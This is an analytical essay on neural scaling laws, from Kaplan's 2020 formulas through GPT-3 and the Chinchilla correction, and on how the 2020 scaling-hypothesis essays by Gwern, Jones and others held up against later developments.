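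Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They varied the number of weights N (usually called parameters) from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the amount of text D from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. In most runs, the model could draw on up to 1,024 tokens at once, processed about 524,000 tokens at each step of gradient descent, and trained for 250,000 steps.

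To measure the effect of size, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on the whole dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For the effect of data, they trained one fairly large model on smaller portions of the text and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. For the effect of computation C, they looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss on each budget. The results fitted three formulas:

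L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula applies only when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance.

These are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the number of weights cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), doubling the data cuts it by about 6%, and doubling the computation cuts it by about 3%. The returns diminish steeply, since each further cut of 3% takes as much computation as all the previous ones together. But the trend was very regular, holding over about six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in computation, though only a little over two in data.

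The network's proportions hardly affected its loss. With the number of weights held fixed, a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but they were worse at later tokens, where a model needs to use much earlier text.

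Kaplan and colleagues had no theory that explained the laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They still used the laws to recommend how to divide computation, C, between a larger model and more text. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text as only C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice when it built GPT-3.

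### GPT-3 and few-shot learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 as having nearly the same design as GPT-2, but with 175 billion weights. The largest earlier model of this kind had 17 billion. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, which OpenAI filtered for quality. The rest came from books, English Wikipedia, and a larger version of GPT-2's training text.

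OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total was 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with some tens for GPT-2. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, which took an estimated 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The most compute-intensive language model of 2020 therefore used only about twice as much computation as a Go program from 2017.

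Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. Until then, developers had usually fine-tuned a model for each task by training it further on labelled examples. In few-shot learning, the tester puts about 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

GPT-3 did far better than GPT-2 on several tests that had been hard for GPT-2. On CoQA, a test of questions about a given text, GPT-2 had scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85 with them. GPT-2 had answered 4% of factual questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 15% without examples and 30% with them. GPT-3 also got 88% of Winograd schemas right, although OpenAI found that 132 of the 273 schemas were in its training text. Its score was only 2.6% lower on the schemas that were definitely absent from that text.

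Questions from other tests also appeared in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues rescored each test using only the questions that did not overlap with the training text and usually found little difference.

### Results across eight sizes

OpenAI trained seven smaller models on the same 300 billion tokens. The table gives few-shot accuracy on three tests. The last column is from an experiment in which about 80 people per model tried to tell that model's short news articles from real ones, so a lower figure means more convincing writing.

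| Weights | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Does one sentence imply another? (ANLI, round 1) | People's accuracy at spotting its articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 76% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 40.4% | 32.5% | 61% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 63.2% | 30.9% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 57.0% | 32.5% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 78.1% | 33.5% | 62% |
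| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 79.1% | 33.1% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 81.3% | 33.3% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 86.4% | 36.8% | 52% |

GPT-3's trivia scores rose steadily with model size. On ANLI, all but the largest model scored 33%, the same as guessing, and the largest did only slightly better. People were barely better than chance at telling GPT-3's articles from human-written ones.

Arithmetic followed a different pattern, with a large jump between the 13-billion-weight model and GPT-3. The smaller model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% on four-digit problems and 29% on multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI searched the training text for its 2,000 three-digit addition problems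 and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, as a person might.

Brown and colleagues could not tell how much GPT-3 was learning from the examples and how much it was recognising tasks it had seen in training. It must have learned to translate in training, since a page of examples is too little to learn French from. The best evidence that it learned from the examples came from artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation inserted between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many.

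### What would 1,000 times more computation do?

Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of these models against the computation that went into them, and fitted a new power law:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

For GPT-3, C is 3,640 and C^−0.048 is about 0.675, so the loss is 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73 nats. The January formula, which was fitted to models no larger than GPT-2, gives 1.76, so it extrapolated very well. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight bend in the curve.

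With 1,000 times as much computation, C is 3.64 million and the formula gives 1.24. One way to picture the difference is to turn the loss back into a probability. A loss of 1.73 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of e^−1.73, or 18%, and a loss of 1.24 corresponds to 29%. (These are geometric averages over all the tokens.)

Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their laws to hold that far. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, but a power law keeps falling toward zero. They also found that their formulas eventually contradict each other. If the amount of text grows only as C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall only about as fast as C^−0.03. The computation law has it falling as C^−0.05, so past some point it gives a lower loss than the data law allows. They put that point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats, though the computation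 figure could be off by about ten times in either direction. GPT-3 was already close to it, and a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would be hundreds of times past it, so the formula's figure of 1.24 is a poor forecast.

Gwern's essay described the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as "halving the validation loss", which seems to confuse bits with nats. GPT-2's perplexity on its own test text was about 10, which corresponds to a loss of 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10) or 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm). GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats is about half of 3.3, but measured in nats throughout, the loss fell by only about a quarter.

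Even that comparison uses two different sets of test text. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) gives a loss of 2.2 for the GPT-3 paper's own model of about GPT-2's size. GPT-3's loss on the same test text was about a fifth lower, which is what the formula predicts for a model with 135 times the computation. OpenAI would have needed nearly two million times the computation to halve the loss at this rate.

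The mistake matters to anyone using GPT-3 to judge how much computation further progress would take. GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall in the loss of much less than half. That makes the abilities more surprising, but it gives less reason to expect another hundredfold increase in computation to cut the loss sharply.

### Why the loss does not show which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic, and the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues found that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by about 0.02, some 40 times as much, so nobody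 could see the new skill in the loss curve.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide changes in capability that look like changes in kind. They compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without showing which technologies are behind the growth.

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is the best-known case, but it was probably less sudden than it looks. Each of the smaller models was two or three times the size of the one before, while GPT-3 was 13 times the size of the next largest. OpenAI had no models in between, where the scores might have risen gradually. The scoring also exaggerated the change. An answer counted only if every digit was right, and under that rule steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets about 13% of three-digit answers right, while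 one that gets each digit right 93% of the time gets about 80%.

This explains some of the jump after the fact, but it would not have helped anyone predict in January 2020 that GPT-3 would be able to add, because the scaling laws don't cover arithmetic.

Low scores could mislead people too. None of the eight models could spell a reversed word forwards. But GPT-3 receives text as tokens, not letters, so it has to work out spelling indirectly. In *GPT-3*, a collection of the model's writing, Gwern showed cases where this encoding made GPT-3 worse at a task than it needed to be. Gwern also thought that OpenAI's prompts were often bad and that the published scores therefore understated what the model could do.

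### Two readings of the same results

Nostalgebraist responded within days in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot built on it, but called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". Other developers had already built transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion weights and found that they worked better than smaller ones, so building a still larger one was not a new idea.

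Nostalgebraist also doubted that the abilities in the paper were useful, and in the comments compared them with those of BERT, a 2018 network that developers fine-tune for each task. Readers of the BERT paper could see that BERT did existing work better, and people adopted it quickly.

A practitioner might be unimpressed by GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned version of BERT with about 300 million weights and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. A company that needed one of these tasks done would have had no good reason to pay for a model more than 500 times the size of BERT. On one of the tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance however OpenAI phrased the question.

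But BERT had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples from these tests, while GPT-3 was given 32 per test. With fewer than eight per test, GPT-3 overtook BERT's average score. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post complained that the post dwelt on minor matters, such as how many different numbers of examples OpenAI had tried. Nostalgebraist asked what the paper's main significance was, and could see an argument that few-shot learning was valuable for its flexibility.

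Finnveden was more interested in where the trend led than in whether GPT-3 was useful. He put all the tests on one scale by subtracting the score that guessing would earn and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the guessing score. For example, a score of 55% on a test with two equally likely answers becomes (55 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 10%. He then plotted the results against each model's loss instead of its size, which let him use the scaling laws to estimate how much computation a given score would take.

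Performance on very different kinds of test improved at similar rates as the loss fell, except on arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the models made no progress at first and then improved very fast. Finnveden thought this was mostly because the tasks are narrow, so a model that has learned the method can apply it every time.

He did not treat the tests as a measure of general intelligence. Models often pass a test by exploiting statistical patterns that its designers missed, and none of these tests required long-term planning or new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a scaled-up language model that beat all the tests would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, though he thought it could probably automate work such as customer service and routine research assistance. He would have been more impressed by one model that reached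 human level on nearly all the tests, given a few examples of each, than by a specialised model that reached it on one.

Nostalgebraist was right that GPT-3 contained no new idea and that cheaper fine-tuned systems beat it on most standard tests, but this was the less useful way to read the paper for forecasting AGI. If making a model larger is enough to improve it broadly, the lack of a new idea is a reason to expect more improvement soon, because developers don't have to wait for a discovery. How far that improvement might go, and whether it could lead to general intelligence, was a separate dispute.

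### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, links this advice, which was wrong, to the building of very large models such as GPT-3.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a model with twice as many weights should get twice as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, with the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion, but on four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion weights on a large range of tests.

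One probable cause of the error is the schedule that Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their runs, which gradually reduced the step size of gradient descent to zero over 250,000 steps. The last small steps usually lower the loss, so the loss partway through such a run is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule could have reached. Kaplan and colleagues had listed as a caveat that they had not tried larger step sizes for short runs.

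The two rules lead to very different models. Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per weight, while GPT-3 had 1.7. At Chinchilla's ratio, OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's computation on a model with about 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens. The gap widens with scale:

| With 1,000 times GPT-3's computation | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Growing GPT-3 by the 2020 rule | 27 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
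| Using Chinchilla's ratio | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion |

Anyone who forecast progress by counting weights would have been badly misled, because the number of weights mattered less than Kaplan and colleagues had thought. The supply of text became a more serious limit. Finnveden had estimated that Common Crawl held a little over a trillion tokens and that developers could probably find at least ten times as much elsewhere. That would have been ample under the 2020 rule, but 32 trillion tokens is more than he was confident they could find.

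The correction also contained errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and found that this formula fitted it poorly and that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. A corrected fit agreed with the other two methods, so the rule that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion still held.

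### How far do the laws reach?

Researchers corrected the scaling laws twice in four years, which is a reason for caution about any particular exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the laws as curves that researchers fit to test results and that differ between studies. The broad finding has lasted better than the exponents. More computation predictably lowers the loss if developers divide it sensibly between model size and data, but each doubling of computation lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

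These laws cover pretraining and do not apply to reinforcement learning. A model gets a score on every token when it predicts text, but when it learns to write software by trial and error, it may work for hours and get a single score at the end, so the same amount of computation gives it much less feedback. Its success rate also cannot rise above 100%, whereas a power law has no such limit. Developers therefore cannot use the exponents from 2020 and 2022 to predict the returns to reinforcement learning, and have to measure those returns separately.

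Brown and colleagues thought in 2020 that text prediction alone would probably reach a limit, because it treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of the physical world. They also suggested that a useful assistant might need to take actions towards a goal instead of only making predictions. They proposed learning from people's judgements, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text, all of which OpenAI and its competitors later did.

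## What did the scaling-hypothesis essays of 2020 argue, and were they right?

OpenAI's researchers expected text prediction alone to reach a limit. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-2 and GPT-3, was more impressed by how far text prediction had come without reaching one. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argued that GPT-3 supported the old and unpopular idea that general intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience on a very large scale. In July 2020, two writers on LessWrong discussed what this might mean for AI risk. A user called orthonormal asked whether larger versions of GPT-3 might become transformative AI without any new discovery, and Andy Jones asked how soon companies could afford to build them.

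### The strong and weak forms

The strong scaling hypothesis says that if researchers take a design they can enlarge without redesigning, such as the transformer, and train ever larger versions on enough varied data, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern argued that this would happen because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. A powerful network would be a weak network made bigger, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, and nobody would have to program planning or common sense separately.

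Gwern attributed a weak form of the hypothesis to DeepMind. On this view, AGI needs very large networks, but researchers must first find the right algorithm for each ability, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Computing power helps them find those algorithms and enlarge the ones that work. Gwern guessed that this would take DeepMind another decade or two. If the strong form is true, a company can reach AGI sooner by spending more on a design it already has.

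Gwern was highly sceptical of the strong form of the scaling hypothesis in 2004, when it seemed like numerology and nobody had a general algorithm worth scaling. Even in 2020, Gwern expected returns from scaling to be shrinking noticeably by 100 billion weights, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, showed no sign of this.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

What people write depends on logic, on how the physical world works, and on what other people know and want. Gwern argued that a model must learn all of this to predict text as well as possible, but that it learns the easy regularities first. The figures below are Gwern's rough illustrations, based on watching small networks train. They give the error in bits per character, where one bit is the error from guessing between two equally likely options.

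| What the model has learned | Error, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often each letter and space occurs | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that start to make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Everything a human reader uses | about 0.7 |

Most of the drop in a model's average prediction error comes before it writes anything sensible. After that, learning an important skill barely changes the average, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. One of Gwern's examples is a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that knows nothing about names and pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Mistakes such as calling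 a character dead ten sentences after calling her alive add far less. Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in error require most of what people call intelligence.

Gwern compared this to differences between people. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it, and most of life consists of such actions. People differ in rare decisions, and a single bad one can put someone in prison. A small average improvement in decisions can therefore matter a great deal if it comes in those rare cases.

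The argument shows what a perfect predictor would need to know, but not that training will ever produce one. Gwern raised this problem and said the argument felt like a magic trick. Theorists already had several methods, such as AIXI, that would solve AI given impossible amounts of computing power, and text prediction might have been another. Logical reasoning might affect so few words that a network would need more text than exists to learn it. The network might have to be absurdly large, its design might be wrong for abstract thought, or it might go on memorising facts forever because each new fact reduces the error a little.

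Gwern concluded from GPT-3 that these obstacles were smaller than they had looked. The model's error was still falling along the curve that OpenAI had measured on much smaller models, and it had learned to pick up tasks from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to. This is good evidence that text prediction had not reached its limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Gwern did not know which abilities the next reduction in error would bring, and knew of nobody who did.

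In a footnote, Gwern attempted a forecast anyway, assuming that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's. By the loss formula, a model would then need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation to predict text as well as a person. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, one would use that much computation in 2027. If the cost of a given result kept halving every 16 months, the $10 trillion would fall to about $1 billion by 2038. Gwern rightly called the extrapolation irresponsible. The figure for human error came mainly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, for which OpenAI had given a human score without a source, and the formula was very unlikely to hold so far beyond GPT-3.

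### Why a large network might generalise

Gwern suggested that a large network contains an enormous number of smaller possible solutions, and that their individual errors average out in favour of simple ones. This could explain why a network with 175 billion weights can handle new problems, even though it has room to memorise a great deal of its training text. Memorising is the quickest way to reduce the error at first, but it is no longer the simplest way once the data is varied enough.

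Addition shows why, because a list of answers grows with every new sum while a general method of adding stays the same size. Gwern thought a network could probably store the answers to tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for the general method. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and 8.1 billion ways to add five-digit numbers. With enough sums in the data, the simplest way to predict the answers is to add. Gwern expected the same pressure toward simple solutions to produce general ways of learning when the data contains enough different tasks.

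Some experiments with video games fit this account. Networks trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels one by one and got worse at others, but networks trained on thousands began to succeed at levels they had never seen. The explanation was tentative, and researchers disagreed about why large networks generalise at all. They also could not use the explanation to calculate how much variety a network needs to learn a particular skill.

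### Moravec's extrapolation and the charge against AI researchers

Gwern credited Hans Moravec with predicting much of this in 1998. Moravec expected computers costing about $1,000 to match the brains of animals ranging from lizards to mice in the 2010s and to rival humans in the 2020s. Supercomputers would be powerful enough earlier, but their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap hardware. Moravec thought this was why their field had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years.

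The start of the deep learning boom fits this well. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition, on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, has said that in about 1981 he and other graduate students ran a neural network for two days and gave up because it had not finished learning. Gwern estimated that a graphics processor from 2020 could do that much computation in less than a millisecond.

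GPT-3 fits Moravec's forecast less well than Gwern suggested. Moravec was right that computing power was holding the field back, but he forecast when a $1,000 machine would match the brain. That date matters less if someone is willing to spend thousands of times as much, and GPT-3 appeared when it did because a company was willing to spend about $5 million to train it.

Gwern used Moravec's record to attack the experts who had dismissed Moravec. They had repeatedly announced that neural networks were about to stop improving, and few had admitted their mistakes. Gwern thought their reassurances about AI risk were worthless because they had no model of how AI progresses and would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Gwern asked anyone still certain that AGI was decades away whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, and what specific result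 would change their mind.

Those are fair questions, but Gwern's own side could not answer the first one either. The believers in scaling were right that larger models would keep improving, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-3's loss very accurately, but none of them had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do. Gwern's criticism is therefore a good reason to ignore confident claims that AI will never do something, but a much weaker reason to accept any particular date for when it will.

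### Jones's overhang

Orthonormal's essay "Developmental Stages of GPTs" compared the GPT models to stages in a child's development. Each model had nearly the same design as the one before but gained new kinds of ability. Orthonormal thought a moderate number of further stages might be enough for transformative AI, though it was unclear how many or how long they would take. One consolation was that building large models early made a hardware overhang less likely.

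Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies might already be able to build transformative AI but not have realised it. In such an overhang, the first company to try would get a system much more capable than anyone expected. Jones thought GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger within months.

The argument depends on the price of a petaflop/s-day. In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations a second, not counting its specialised circuits for AI. A petaflop/s therefore required about 33 chips, which cost $333,000. Over a year, that is $913 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000. A gaming card cost $1,000 and, by Jones's figures, could reach 125 trillion operations a second with its specialised circuits. Eight of these cards provide a petaflop/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day, which Jones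 rounded to $25.

| Training computation | Cost at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | Cost at $25 per petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3,640 petaflop/s-days) | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Jones put the total very roughly at $100 billion. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would cost less than 4% of that at the higher price and less than 0.1% at the lower one, which Jones doubted anyone could achieve. A single company paying the higher price would have had to commit about 9% of its $40 billion, a large but possible bet. Google's sister company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars.

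Jones also looked for limits other than money. A thousandfold increase might take 500,000 chips working together instead of 500, and nobody had shown how to connect that many. If several companies scaled up a hundredfold at once, they could use up Nvidia's supply. OpenAI's scaling laws were expected to break down not far beyond GPT-3, though a commenter suggested that models that read longer passages might get further. Jones thought some of these problems could take more than a few months to solve, but none looked permanent.

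If a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation clearly beat people at a wide range of work, Jones expected investment to keep growing until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world's income. Otherwise, progress would probably slow to the pace at which chips improve.

Training a model also takes much more computation than using it, which creates another kind of overhang. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. The computers that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens in the same time, enough to fill nine million long books. Gwern pointed out that whoever trains a powerful model can immediately run thousands of copies of it on the same hardware.

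Some readers worried that Jones had written a persuasive case for other companies to compete with OpenAI. LessWrong's moderators promoted the post anyway, partly because it had already spread widely and partly because people concerned about safety would need to coordinate. Others in the thread wondered whether safety researchers had prepared for the wrong kind of AI. One commenter said that much of their work would help make "a hypothetical kind of AI safe" instead of the prosaic systems that companies were building. Another imagined a small organisation that had worked since 2010 on how to align scaled-up versions of that year's AI. It might have attracted talent and funding early, or most of its work might have been useless by 2015.

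By July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on AI safety at Anthropic, thought prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get". *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* includes this among a collection of similar remarks.

### Did GPT-3 understand anything?

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), they described a person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Its continuations of other stories included a lawyer wearing a bathing suit to court and a suggestion to saw a door in half to get a table through the doorway. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*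 lists the results of all 157 tests.

One reply was that a bad answer may reflect a bad prompt. Gwern liked to say that sampling a model's text can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Marcus and Davis accepted that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they presented it as a multiple-choice test about dangerous mixtures, but they pointed out that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a serious objection to relying on GPT-3 for advice but a weaker one to the scaling hypothesis, because a model that sometimes answers correctly may need only more training to do so reliably.

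In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a later version of GPT-3. He gave it four and a half points out of six on a selection of the prompts GPT-3 had failed, and it passed five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Its answer to the table prompt was now to take the legs off. Alexander granted that this did not prove Marcus wrong, since someone could patch every flaw critics had found in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent.

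Alexander credited the improvement to size. But by 2022, OpenAI had also trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using examples and ratings from people. His test can't separate the effect of size from the effect of this training, so it is better evidence against Marcus and Davis than for the strong scaling hypothesis.

### Byrnes's doubts about transformers

Steven Byrnes, who studied the brain to think about AGI, made a more technical objection in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" says that the best method for a problem will be a general one that takes advantage of computation. Byrnes pointed out that such a method may still be the wrong one for the problem, however much computation it gets. He had very low confidence in the details, and in 2023 he added a warning not to assume he still agreed with them.

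Byrnes worried most about GPT-3's ability to develop new concepts. It can use an idea from its prompt while the prompt is there, but its weights stay the same. He thought this would limit it to going a step or two beyond ideas already common in its training text. Inventing a gadget may take hundreds of insights, each dependent on earlier ones that the inventor has already absorbed.

He also thought that GPT-3 did too little calculation for each token. It can pass its input through only 96 layers before it has to produce one. Byrnes compared this to the first tenth of a second or so of human thought. But people can keep staring at a faulty line of code until they see the problem.

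A commenter replied that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a problem it had earlier got wrong if the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through, because it could then use what it had already written. Byrnes agreed that this helped somewhat, but he thought the model might need perhaps 30 layers just to recover an idea from the text, which would leave too few to build much on it.

The commenter's observation proved important. AI companies later used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these models can work on a problem for as long as their developers allow. This largely overcame Byrnes's objection about time without replacing the transformer, though it took more than making GPT-3 larger. His objection about new concepts has held up better, since a model's weights still do not change in ordinary use.

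Byrnes and Gwern also argued over whether a network can learn to search. Byrnes noted that DeepMind's programmers had written AlphaZero's search procedure by hand, and guessed that a network that had to learn such a procedure might run it a million times less efficiently. Gwern answered that researchers had already built planning into neural networks without such a penalty, and that a larger network could learn to choose good moves without searching. Another commenter cited an experiment on a 9 × 9 Go board in which a program similar to AlphaZero fell below the level of a strong amateur without its search. Byrnes withdrew his general claim about neural networks but kept a narrower one, that any given design will be very inefficient at some kinds of computation.

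The exchange showed that Gwern's position was more moderate than the slogan "just make it bigger". Byrnes had listed six views, ranging from the view that any existing network would become AGI if scaled up to the view that AGI would have nothing in common with neural networks. Gwern's answer was closest to the third, that AGI would require at least some improvements to existing designs. One reason was that researchers find good designs by trial and error, so they need enough computation for many failed training runs as well as a successful one.

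### How the predictions about spending turned out

Nine months after writing the essay, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'". Nobody had announced a project close to 100 times GPT-3's size, and Jones now thought one was very unlikely within 18 months of the essay, though a tenfold increase still seemed possible. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, came close to a tenfold increase about 20 months after the essay. It had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3.

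Jones still thought that companies could afford far larger models, but had been wrong about how quickly executives would want them. GPT-3 had made Jones drop everything to work on AI safety, and Jones had assumed that other people were reacting almost as strongly. The people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince, which Jones was "not unhappy about".

Gwern had expected this reluctance, and argued in the 2020 essay that an arms race was unlikely because OpenAI's rivals had the money and computers but did not believe in scaling. By late October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, no other company had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion weights. For the first year or so, Gwern's forecast was better than Jones's.

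*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote in May 2022, reported that several organisations had by then built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, were both prioritising scaling. Gwern still predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity frightened competitors into releasing their own models. In notes added in 2025, Gwern called that prediction the most important one the review got wrong and compared ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that started the space race.

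The original essay had also asked whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race to build a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, video and other data, and used as the core of an agent that learns thousands of tasks, such as coding, by reinforcement. This sounded ridiculous in 2020. In October 2025 Gwern added the answer "Roughly, yes." That fairly describes what companies went on to build, but by Gwern's own account ChatGPT started the race, two and a half years after GPT-3.

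Some of the technical forecasts from 2022 did well. Gwern thought AI might be close to a breakthrough in mathematics, and by 2025 models had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Others remain unsettled. Gwern had expected the largest image models to stop misclassifying pictures because of tiny, deliberate changes, like the one that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. By 2025 nobody had shown this, partly because researchers had turned to other problems.

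### Was predicting the next word enough?

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, believed in scaling earlier than almost anyone. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and was giving way to an age of research. Companies had loved pretraining, he explained, because it was a low-risk investment, since more data and computation reliably gave a better model. But the supply of data is finite. He did not think that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

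Jones had considered this limit in 2020 and dismissed it. Jones assumed that data should grow with the square root of computation, so a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would need about 32 times as much text, or 10 trillion tokens. The world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. The estimate was sensible, but it treated every book as available for training, and the Chinchilla results later raised the requirement to about 32 trillion tokens. Jones was right that data would not stop the first large increases, but it became a problem once companies had used most of the text that was easy to collect.

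Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A model can win programming contests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. Sutskever suspected that companies were choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resembled the tests they wanted their models to pass. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would probably have the better career.

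Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He had a stake in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue new research ideas and had less computing power than the largest laboratories.

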